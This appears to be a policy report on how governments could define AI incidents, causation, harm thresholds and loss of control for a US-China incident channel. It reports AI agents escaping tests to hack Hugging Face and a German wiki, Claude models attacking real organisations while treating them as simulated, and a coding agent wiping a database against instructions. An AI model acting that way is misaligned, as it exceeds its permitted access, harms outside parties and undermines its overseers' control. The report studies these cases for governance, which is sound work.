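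OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation, according to Gomez and colleagues. This figure is alarming, but it cannot give an attributable fraction without a comparison group, which is hard to find when so many people use chatbots. A company could randomly assign users to two versions of a model to measure how many more cases one version causes than the other. Regulators might find that more useful than a comparison with no chatbot.

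A population figure is hard to apply in courts, which decide one case at a time. In many countries a claimant has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If nothing else distinguishes the 500 cases, each has a 60% chance of being due to the chatbot, so all 500 people would win although the chatbot caused only 300 of the cases. If the rates were 3 and 2, the attributable fraction would be 33%, and all 300 claimants would lose although the chatbot had caused 100 of the cases. Governments don't have this problem when they are only deciding whether a product needs attention, because 300 extra cases a year are a reason to act whoever the patients are.

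### Recording doubt

Evidence about causes is usually incomplete when someone first reports an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts alleged harms, and its editors have introduced labels for how certain a causal claim is. Gomez and colleagues also use confidence levels. In the first step of their incident escalation procedure, the assessor judges whether AI was a causal factor and how confident they are in that judgment.

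Drug safety has a longer tradition of grading causation. The World Health Organization's system for suspected side effects includes the grades "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". Assessors look at the timing, at other explanations and at whether the symptoms stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug. Unlike doctors, AI investigators who have the model and the logs can run the same input a hundred times and count how often the same error appears. In the frigate case, this could show that the software reliably mistakes that trawler for a minelayer, but not what the captain would have done without the report.

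Cases in which AI's causal role is unknown also need a different label from cases in which it had none. Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. In another case, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems had flagged the violent conversations of a user who later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues' procedure excluded both cases. They regard AI in the shooting as a possible means of detection that was outside the causal chain. That is reasonable if the question is whether AI caused the attack, though the company's alleged failure to report may still have been a cause. New evidence could show that AI played a part in the ricin plot, so its role there would be better recorded as "unknown" than as "none".

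Two governments with the same evidence and the same definition of causation can still disagree about whether to report an incident, because one reports when a causal link is "possible" and the other only when it is "probable". Some European deadlines for general-purpose models already start from a "reasonable suspicion" of a causal link, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An agreement between governments could also specify the level of certainty that triggers reporting.

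### Who answers for a company's agent

The models that escaped in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Cameron writes in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 16 July, reported it to law enforcement and said it did not know whose models were responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were its own. So for five days, Hugging Face knew that AI had caused the harm but not whose AI it was.

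National law does not settle who answers for harm caused by an AI agent, even when the company is known. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that victims' duties to notify others are unchanged, but that it is less clear who answers for an agent's acts. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that an advocacy group has sued OpenAI on the ground that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

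Such cases also cross borders. OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site in May to share test answers, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Germany could hold the United States responsible under international law only if the hijacking was attributable to the American state and broke one of its international obligations.

The rules for attributing conduct to a state are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. In *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), two Chinese and two European lawyers agree that these rules reflect customary law, which binds states without a treaty. They distinguish legal attribution from technical attribution, which traces where a cyber operation came from, and from political attribution, in which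 a government publicly names a culprit. A public accusation alone doesn't entitle a state to take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful.

Under Article 4, a state answers for its own organs, such as its armed forces. Under Article 7, it answers for them even when they exceed their orders. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military officer who uses official systems to disable another country's power grid without permission. If US Cyber Command ran an AI agent that broke into the wrong network, the United States would probably have to answer for the intrusion too.

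A private company is not normally an organ of the state. Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but testing a commercial model is not an exercise of that authority. This leaves Article 8, which covers people acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have disagreed about how much control is necessary.

The International Court of Justice set the stricter test, "effective control", in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court did not attribute their abuses to the United States because there was not enough proof that it had controlled the specific operations in which the abuses occurred. In the *Tadić* case in 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only "overall control" of an organised armed group. A state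 has overall control if it pays for or equips the group and also helps to plan or coordinate its military activity in general. The International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, but Chatham House (2026), in a chapter on hackers who work for states, finds that overall control is generally considered sufficient in the law of armed conflict.

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the network of a Chinese university. The two tests would give these results:

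| Role of the US government | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the agent escaped from a company test | No | No |
| It funded the company and supplied its computers | No | No |
| It helped to plan the company's hacking campaign but had no part in this break-in | No | Yes, if the test applies to companies |
| It directed this break-in | Yes | Yes |

The tests differ only in the third row, and even there the overall control test would have to be extended, because the judges designed it for armed groups. The case is harder if the government orders an AI agent into one network and the agent moves on to another by itself. The commission's commentary on Article 8 distinguishes unauthorised conduct that was incidental to the mission from conduct that clearly went beyond it. That distinction is difficult to apply to an agent that picks its own route to a goal. Chen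 and colleagues warn more generally that AI can obscure the human agency that state responsibility traditionally requires.

Governments may also understand "effective control" differently. The Tsinghua CISS glossary, which borrows both tests for its entry on loss of control, describes effective control as requiring proof that the state directly ordered the acts. This is a stricter test than Article 8, where instructions are only one of the possible links. A government that supervised each stage of a break-in without ordering it might escape responsibility under the Chinese wording but not under the court's. A government position collected by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, requires effective control over the operations and doesn't mention direct orders.

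On any of these readings, the United States would not be responsible for the German wiki hack as if it had carried it out itself, but it could still be responsible for its own failures. States have a duty not to knowingly let their territory be used to harm the rights of other states, so the United States would be in a worse position if it knew that a company's agents were breaking into foreign networks and did nothing. For military systems, *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* also considers responsibility that arises before use, when a state fails to ensure during development or purchase that a system complies with international law.

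### Causes without blame

A government may worry that admitting its AI system caused a harm also means admitting responsibility. Civil aviation investigates the cause of an accident separately from liability. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built it can take part. The inquiry's only purpose is to prevent future accidents, and courts decide any liability in separate proceedings.

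An inquiry's final report lists causes and contributing factors. A contributing factor is something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Investigators can include a faulty system without proving that it was decisive. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in 2018, Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including a sensor that a workshop had miscalibrated and flight-control software that relied on a single sensor. They did not have to divide blame between the manufacturer and the workshop.

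The no-blame rule doesn't stop governments from disagreeing about causes. When another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following year, Ethiopian and American investigators agreed that the same software had pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Ethiopians attributed the false sensor reading behind it to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The Americans thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and they wanted more about the crew in the report. Each account favored the country that gave it, although that doesn't make either wrong.

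A similar rule could help the US-China incident channel. Washington could acknowledge that a chatbot's false report had sent aircraft towards a Chinese freighter without conceding that anyone had broken the law. But Annex 13 doesn't cover military aircraft, and governments would probably resist a joint inquiry into a special forces operation. Access to evidence is another obstacle. Crash investigators can usually recover the wreckage and flight recorders, but an AI agent's logs remain with the company that ran it. MIT Technology Review reported in September that OpenAI had still not disclosed some crucial details of the Hugging Face break-in.

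Aviation investigators also start by assuming that the event was an accident, and they must alert the security authorities if they suspect a deliberate attack. When an AI agent breaks into a system, it may take days to find out whether the break-in was an accident or an attack. For the five days before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face believed that criminals had attacked it.

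## Defining risk and the amount of harm that counts

After a government establishes that an AI system caused a harm, it still has to decide whether the harm was large enough to concern another government. The US and Chinese texts of September 2026 promise talks on "risks and benefits", and Bessent later spoke of alerts for "serious" incidents, but neither phrase comes with an amount of harm. Some laws and glossaries do give amounts, but their figures for a "catastrophic" risk range from just over 50 people to 280 million.

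### Three meanings of "risk"

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability that a harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for people who draft product safety standards, has almost the same definition and distinguishes risk from hazard. A loose roof tile is a hazard, and the risk depends on how likely it is to hit someone and how badly it would hurt them.

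ISO 31000, a general risk management standard for organisations, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, depending on what the organisation wants. Suppose an AI company delays a powerful model by six months to test it. The delay is hardly a risk under the AI Act, because it is difficult to name anyone it harms, but under ISO 31000 it is a risk for any government whose objective is to lead the world in AI.

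Governments also differ in their objectives. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, analyse the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards committee released in September 2025. They think it reflects the Communist Party's fear of losing control over information, along with fears about jobs and AI escaping human control. A chatbot that answers truthfully about a banned subject threatens the party's objective of controlling information, but many American officials would see no risk in it.

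In everyday speech, "risk" often means the harm itself, as in "unemployment is one of the risks of AI". People can therefore seem to disagree when they are only using the word differently. If an American official calls the risk of an AI-designed pandemic enormous and a Chinese official calls it small, they may both believe that such a pandemic would be terrible but is unlikely.

### Agreeing on a hazard and ranking it differently

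Two governments that both use the AI Act's definition can still rank the same hazards differently, because the definition doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. The usual method is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. Suppose American and Chinese experts agree on these invented estimates:

| Hazard | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
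|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch software sends ambulances to the wrong addresses | 1 in 2 | 40 | 20 |
| An AI system helps someone release a dangerous virus | 1 in 100,000 | 2 million | 20 |

A government that only multiplies probability by harm will rank the two equally. Another might put the virus first, because two million deaths at once could overwhelm its hospitals and perhaps bring down the state. A health minister who expects to be in office for two years might put the ambulances first.

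A Chinese draft standard of July 2026 also combines probability and severity. According to China Briefing's *China’s Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*, an application's overall level follows the highest and strictest standard that applies to it. An AI tutor with four trivial risks and one major risk would presumably count as "major", even though it might seem fairly safe if a regulator averaged the five.

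For advanced AI, probabilities are a bigger source of disagreement. In the 2023 forecasting exercise, the worried group's final median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If both groups considered the outcome equally bad, multiplying probability by harm would make the risk about 170 times as large for the worried group. Better wording would not narrow that gap, but it can clear up disagreements that are only apparent. For example, a 1% chance each year adds up to about 40% over 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395), so officials who quote "1%" and "40%" may have the same estimate in mind.

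### Fifty people or a fifth of a nation

California's SB 53 has the best-known numerical threshold. Under the text in AGORA, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer's activities must "materially contribute" to the harm, and the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
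- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's term, figures and three kinds of behaviour. An incident with 70 deaths and little damage would have fallen below the original threshold but is above the new one. The amended text also provides that a fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*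 reports.

The American experts in the dialogue with Tsinghua use the same term for something far larger. Brookings calls a risk catastrophic if the event would do permanent harm to a fifth or more of a country's people, or would leave at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. A risk is existential if the same proportions apply to the whole world. In round numbers, the population threshold works out as follows:

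| Place | Population | 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6 million | 1.2 million |
| United States | 340 million | 68 million |
| China | 1.4 billion | 280 million |
| World | 8.2 billion | 1.6 billion |

An event that killed two million people would therefore be catastrophic in Singapore, but it would not reach the population threshold in the United States or China. Even the Soviet Union's loss of about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly 14% of its population, would not reach the threshold if only deaths were counted.

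The infrastructure threshold is much easier to reach, because the infrastructure has to become unusable immediately "but not necessarily permanently". In April 2025, a power cut unrelated to AI hit nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal for much of a day. Trains stopped, and card payments and phone networks failed in many places. If more than half of Spain's infrastructure was unusable that afternoon, the power cut was a catastrophe under the glossary's wording. The definition is surely meant to cover only worse events, and a minimum duration would fix the problem.

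### Where the 20% comes from

For both definitions, Brookings cites a book about American defence planning in the 1960s by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, two former Pentagon officials. The *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian summarises the relevant argument. American officials wanted enough nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack, and decided this meant being able to destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Enthoven and Smith called the figure a "judgment" by the secretary of defense, which the president and Congress accepted.

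Cost also mattered, because each additional warhead would do less extra damage for the money. The Pentagon's analysts calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15% of the population, and destroy 59% of industrial capacity. They calculated that 200 warheads would kill 21% of the population and destroy 72% of industrial capacity.

So the number was originally a judgment about how much destruction the United States should be able to threaten, given what it would cost. The calculations don't show that a country collapses at the point where it loses 20% of its people. The glossary gives no reason for reusing the figures to define a catastrophe. They may still be reasonable for experts on nuclear strategy, who need a word for events on the scale of a nuclear war, but they are a poor choice for an incident channel. The channel would be of little use if it weren't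 used until 68 million Americans had been permanently harmed.

### Existential risk and humanity's potential

Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, defined it as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* similarly defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Philosophers who write about existential risk generally define it in terms like these rather than by a share of the population.

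A pandemic that killed 1.7 billion people would be existential under the glossary. Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, it would be existential only if the 6.5 billion survivors could never recover. They might be able to, since European societies recovered from the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. Ord would also count a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow as an existential catastrophe, even if it came to power without killing anyone, because humanity would have lost almost all of its potential. The glossary would cover such a dictatorship only if living under it counts as permanent harm.

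Bostrom's and Ord's definitions explain why some people think extinction is far worse than the death of 99% of humanity. They don't work as operational definitions, because no official could observe that humanity had lost its potential, and people disagree about what that potential is.

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, says that people use "catastrophic" and "existential" inconsistently and sometimes interchangeably. It separates the terms by how well states can respond. An emergency needs a local response, and a disaster needs a regional one. A catastrophe needs the highest level of state response, and the state at first cannot manage the effects or mismanages them. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. This scheme fits how governments work, since officials usually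 know which level of government is in charge. But it makes the category depend on competence. The same flood could be a disaster in the Netherlands and a catastrophe in a country with no flood defences. A government might also be reluctant to call an event a catastrophe if the word implied that it had mismanaged the event.

Chinese experts also use "existential risk" loosely. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who welcomed Framework 2.0's inclusion of "existential risks" and gave the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction as an example. Most attacks with such weapons would leave humanity's potential intact, so Hong's example is closer to catastrophic risk as defined in Californian law.

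### Definitions without a number

In finance, a systemic risk is the danger that one failure, such as a bank's collapse, spreads through the whole system. The EU's AI Act applies the term to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from one product to others that depend on it.

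The Act gives no figure for a "significant" impact. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed a definition of "significant risk", in a text that Digital Policy Alert reproduces. It combined severity, intensity, probability, the duration of the effects and the ability to affect one person, several people or a particular group. The definition didn't say how much of each was enough, and the final Act doesn't include it. The Act does presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that is easy to check but measures the model rather than the harm.

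SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, also gives no harm figures for China's Framework 2.0. The framework has five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on where people use an application, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A translation tool for tourists would presumably get a low grade, and an autonomous controller for a national power grid a high one. The framework isn't binding, and Sheehan and Singer call its grading system "relatively high-level", since it leaves regulators in each sector to adapt the grades.

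Chinese regulators may well add numerical thresholds. The names of the top four levels closely match the four grades in China's 2007 rules on workplace accidents, which have them. An accident belongs in the top grade if it kills at least 30 people, seriously injures at least 100 or causes direct losses of at least 100 million yuan, about $14 million. If regulators applied those figures to AI, their highest category would have a lower threshold than California's "catastrophic" for deaths and damage, but not for injuries.

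### One event under every definition

Imagine that an AI agent built on an American company's frontier model evades the company's control and shuts down much of Italy's power grid during a heat wave. Engineers restore power within two weeks. By then 5,000 people have died, and fires and ruined equipment have caused $20 billion in damage. Less than half of the country's infrastructure stopped working. Most of the definitions apply to risks rather than events, so the table shows how each would classify the risk of this event.

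| Definition | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Catastrophic | Deaths are 100 times the threshold and damage is 20 times |
| Brookings, catastrophic | No | The dead are less than 0.01% of Italians |
| Brookings, existential | No | The world's population and infrastructure are almost untouched |
| Bostrom and Ord | Not existential | Italy recovers |
| CNAS | Probably catastrophic | The national government has to take charge and cannot cope at first |
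| EU AI Act | Probably systemic | An advanced model's capabilities endanger public safety, and other products may use the same model |
| Framework 2.0 | Probably one of the top two levels | The agent is autonomous and operates in a critical setting on a national scale |

The result under the glossary would be the same if the event happened in the United States, China or Singapore. In Singapore, 5,000 deaths would be about 0.08% of the population. That number of deaths would reach 20% only in a country of 25,000 people or fewer, such as Palau. The sharpest contradiction in the table is between two American definitions of the same term. An official from Sacramento and an American participant in the Tsinghua dialogue could therefore disagree about whether the risk was catastrophic, even if they fully agreed about what could happen to Italy.

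Small changes to the story also change the answers. If the 5,000 deaths came from 100 separate incidents over a year, each with 50 deaths and $200 million in damage, the total would be the same, but no incident would pass California's threshold, which requires *more than* 50 deaths in a *single* incident. If the agent had belonged to the US government and its operation had been lawful, SB 53 would not cover the risk, because the law excludes lawful federal activity. That exclusion is understandable in a state law about companies, but a treaty that copied the wording would exclude many of the military cases that worry China most.

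### What the thresholds leave out

SB 53 specifies an amount of harm but not a probability. The risk only has to be "foreseeable and material", so a company could argue that a one-in-a-million chance is immaterial and a regulator could argue the opposite. Drafters can be more precise by specifying both. In 2001 Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published guidance on major industrial sites. It proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as an intolerable risk if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. This rule works because engineers have decades of data on how often valves and tanks fail, but nobody has comparable data on frontier models.

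Most of the thresholds also ignore whether the harm can be undone. If thieves copy the weights of a powerful model, the theft damages no buildings and may hurt nobody that day, but the company can never be sure it has recovered every copy. Gomez and colleagues treat irreversibility as a separate criterion in their procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response. Their assessors check whether responders can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical systems and return society to its earlier state. The stolen weights would fail the containment check, while the Italian blackout would pass most of the checks within two weeks, although the deaths could not be reversed.

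Some harms don't fit a scale based on deaths and dollars. In early 2026, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues rated this case and the psychological harm to chatbot users on an existing five-level severity scale. Neither reached level 4, "severe", in any category, although regulators clearly treated both as severe. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine these ratings. SB 53 would miss the psychological harm for another reason, because a chatbot that deepens someone's delusions isn't doing any of the three things on California's list.

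Chinese documents give more space to such harms. Framework 2.0 warns that people may form an "emotional dependence" on humanlike AI products, according to China Daily, and the 2026 draft standard has separate domains for ethics and for effects on people's thinking. But listing a harm doesn't measure it. The EU has the same difficulty with fundamental rights. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a research project with Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the AI Act's definition of risk implies quantification, while the Act also applies the word to rights, which lawyers assess qualitatively. A regulator can estimate how often a hiring system unfairly rejects women, but it is much less clear what number to assign to the severity of that harm.

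### Choosing the number

Better data could help with several of these problems, but not with the choice between a percentage of a country's population and a fixed number of people. A percentage makes sense if the main concern is whether a nation survives, since Singapore could not lose 1.2 million people and carry on as before. But it also makes 60 million American deaths count for less under the definition than 1.2 million Singaporean deaths. A fixed number counts every life equally but ignores how well a country can cope. Both choices are consistent with the meaning of "catastrophic".

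Putting deaths and money in the same rule requires another judgement, about how much money is equivalent to a death. Under California's two thresholds, the figure is $20 million per person, and a serious injury counts the same as a death. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024 when it compared the costs and benefits of safety rules. California's legislators probably just wanted two round numbers, but anyone who applies the law has to accept the resulting ratio. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds in their own severity scale also "encode value judgments" and favour harms that are easy to count, such as casualties and property damage.

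Interests affect the choice too, since a low threshold would leave the country with the most frontier models with the most to explain.

The US and Chinese governments could narrow the options before choosing a threshold for their channel. They could estimate how many calls a year would follow from thresholds of 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, and how often the government receiving a call could use the information. If a threshold of 10 meant three calls a year, and one of them allowed the other country to protect its power grid, that would be a strong argument for that threshold. The two governments would still have to decide whether protecting the grid was worth two embarrassing calls about accidents that endangered no one abroad.

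## Defining loss of control over an AI system

California's law treats a model that evades its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophe, and Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November talks to settle which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. Governments can't act on either idea without knowing what loss of control means. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes one AI policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date". In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues write that even people who discuss loss of control at length rarely establish what control is.

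### The two glossaries

Brookings defines loss of control as a context in which humans are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The entry mentions possible causes, such as deception and misalignment (the pursuit of goals that nobody intended), but doesn't require any of them.

Li Qiang, a professor of military law, wrote the Chinese entry for Tsinghua CISS. Li found no established Chinese definition for AI and started from the ordinary meaning of the word, the opposite of control. Under Li's definition, either of two conditions is enough:

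- The system fails to operate in accordance with the objectives humans intended.
- Humans cannot exercise "effective oversight and intervention" over it.

The first condition has no counterpart in the American definition. If a delivery robot heads for the wrong house while its operator watches, ready to press the stop button, this counts as loss of control under the Chinese definition but not the American one. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish misalignment from loss of control, because people might still control a misaligned system if they have good enough safeguards.

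The first condition is narrower in Chinese than in English because the Chinese requires that the system *cannot* (不能) operate as intended, whereas the English requires only that it *fails* to. If the robot takes one wrong turn, it has failed, but it may still be able to find the right house.

The second condition resembles the American definition, but it requires only one of its two elements to be missing. On an ordinary reading, the American definition requires people to have lost both direction and oversight, just as someone who is "unable to read or write" can do neither. If a trading program works too fast for anyone to follow but its owner can switch it off at any time, the owner can direct it, at least crudely, but cannot oversee it. Only the Chinese definition counts this as loss of control. The American experts may not have intended that result, and a few extra words in their definition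 would change it.

Li's entry also includes loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. This comes from China's Framework 2.0, which warns that terrorists could use AI systems to learn how to make such weapons. Many American officials would call that misuse, since the system does what its user asks. But English has a similar usage. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that nuclear regulators use "loss of control" for missing radioactive material as well as for runaway chain reactions. If China and the United States promised to warn each other about serious losses of control, and a chatbot then gave an extremist a recipe for a nerve agent, China might expect a warning that the United States didn't think it had to give.

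### How hard it is to regain control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, uses a much stricter definition, under which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition had required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues objected that this left it unclear whether loss of control included cases where recovery was possible but very expensive. The new wording includes those cases, although it doesn't specify how much is extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses the older phrase. It explicitly includes both cases in which people passively cede control and cases in which AI systems actively undermine it.

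The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which makers of the most advanced models can sign, defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Unlike the Safety Report, it does not require that control be hard to regain. Stix and colleagues argue that today's systems can already meet the Code's definition. They cite a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being told not to change anything. The user could not reliably direct the agent, but regaining control was easy, so the case falls outside the Safety Report's definition.

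A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines loss of control more broadly still. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which qualifies, including breaking rules that humans have set and operating "beyond the scope intended" by designers or operators. Only the last item, unpredictable behaviour, mentions harm. A shop's chatbot that helps a customer with algebra arguably meets this definition, because it is operating beyond its intended scope.

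### Degrees of loss of control

Because definitions of loss of control cover anything from help with algebra to human extinction, some researchers divide it into degrees. Stix and colleagues propose three. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in extinction. They put the line between the first two at $1.4 billion in damage, a 2011 US government threshold for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation.

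The scheme is meant to measure both the severity of harm and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. In practice the researchers used the same estimate of economic damage for both. A failure that destroyed $2 billion in ten minutes and then stopped would therefore get the same persistence score as one that did the same damage over a year while engineers struggled to end it. The scheme is also untested at the lower end. In the 130 works the team reviewed, only 12 passages described a scenario concretely enough for the team to estimate its economic damage, and the lowest estimate was about $30 billion. The researchers say their boundaries are not exact.

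*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the Safety Report's definition and divides it by what responders should do. If regaining control would be impossible, only prevention is useful. If it would be extremely costly, the response depends on whether the loss is accidental or adversarial. Accidental loss calls for automatic circuit breakers, while adversarial loss, in which the system works to undermine human control, calls for escalating measures against the system. This division is sensible for planning but harder to use during an emergency, when responders may not yet know whether recovery is possible or what the system is trying to do.

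### Borrowing tests from the law on armed groups

Li suggests drawing a standard from another source, the "overall control" and "effective control" tests for whether a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group or individuals. Li proposes applying both tests by analogy, with "the AI system" in place of the group or individuals.

The substitution is incomplete because it leaves the state as the controller. Companies run most advanced AI systems, so a usable version would also have to replace "state" with "operator". Even then, the tests would give strange results. An operator has overall control if it finances, trains or equips the system and also plans or coordinates its work. Nearly every AI company does this for its own models, so a company would pass the test even while a model ignored its commands to shut down. Effective control, as Li words it, requires a direct order for the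 specific act. An agent that books a holiday takes dozens of steps that nobody specifically ordered, so its operator would lack effective control even when the agent was working as intended.

The tests don't work as definitions of loss of control because courts use them to decide, after the fact, whose act something was. Loss of control is about whether anyone can still intervene. A state that armed and directed a militia may be responsible for its attacks even if the state could no longer have stopped them. Linking the two questions would also give governments a bad incentive, since they could argue that they weren't responsible for an AI system's actions by proving they had lost control of it. Software can't stand trial, whereas the commanders of a militia that escapes a state's control can.

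Li's distinction between control over a whole operation and control over a particular act is still useful. Chin and colleagues similarly say that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. They add that control is relative to who holds it.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Real cases show how much the choice of definition matters. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, which dated from January, and assessed the behaviour in more detail. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each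 of which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real.
- An internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it concluded that the system was real.
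- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found that the models had kept to their assigned exercises and had not tried to hide what they did. The table applies each definition to the four incidents, with Li's legal tests adapted to companies.

| Definition | Loss of control? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Probably not | Staff were able to stop the runs and read the records |
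| Tsinghua CISS | Yes | Oversight was not effective, since nobody noticed for months |
| Safety Report and Singapore Consensus | No | Regaining control was easy |
| EU Code | Yes, as Stix and colleagues read it | Anthropic could not "reliably direct" the models |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | The models went beyond the intended scope |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, the lowest degree | The known damage appears to be far below $1.4 billion |
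| Overall control | No | Anthropic trained and equipped the models and planned the tests |
| Effective control | Yes | Nobody ordered attacks on real organisations |

The Brookings result depends on the meaning of "unable". Anthropic's staff could have intervened at any moment, but they didn't know there was anything to stop. If being unaware counts as being unable, the result changes from no to yes.

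It is less clear whether the incidents met the other Chinese condition, about intended objectives. In July Anthropic wrote that the models had done what the exercise asked, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless about harm. The incidents meet the condition on the September account but arguably not on the July one. Negotiators who used only this condition would have to decide whether "intended objectives" means the task people set or the outcome they wanted.

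The research model decided to stop its attack, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same exercise, it continued in most cases. The stop was therefore a lucky outcome, and a company that depends on luck to stop an attack cannot reliably direct its model.

None of the definitions specifies *which* humans must have control. Anthropic could have ended the runs, but the organisations under attack could not, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. If the next agent enters a Chinese network, the Chinese government will not be much reassured that someone in San Francisco can stop it.

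### What an operational version would need

An operational definition could start with an operator's ability to stop the system. For example, it could require that the system, and every copy or program it has started, cease to act within 60 seconds of a stop command. The American glossary has a similar idea in its entry on "AI governability", which includes the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways, but its entry on loss of control doesn't refer to it.

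A stop test alone would have missed all four incidents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses a method from safety engineering that separates four ways for control to fail:

1. The operator has correct information but gives a wrong command.
2. The operator acts on wrong or late information.
3. The operator gives the right command, but it never reaches the system.
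4. The command arrives, and the system doesn't respond as expected.

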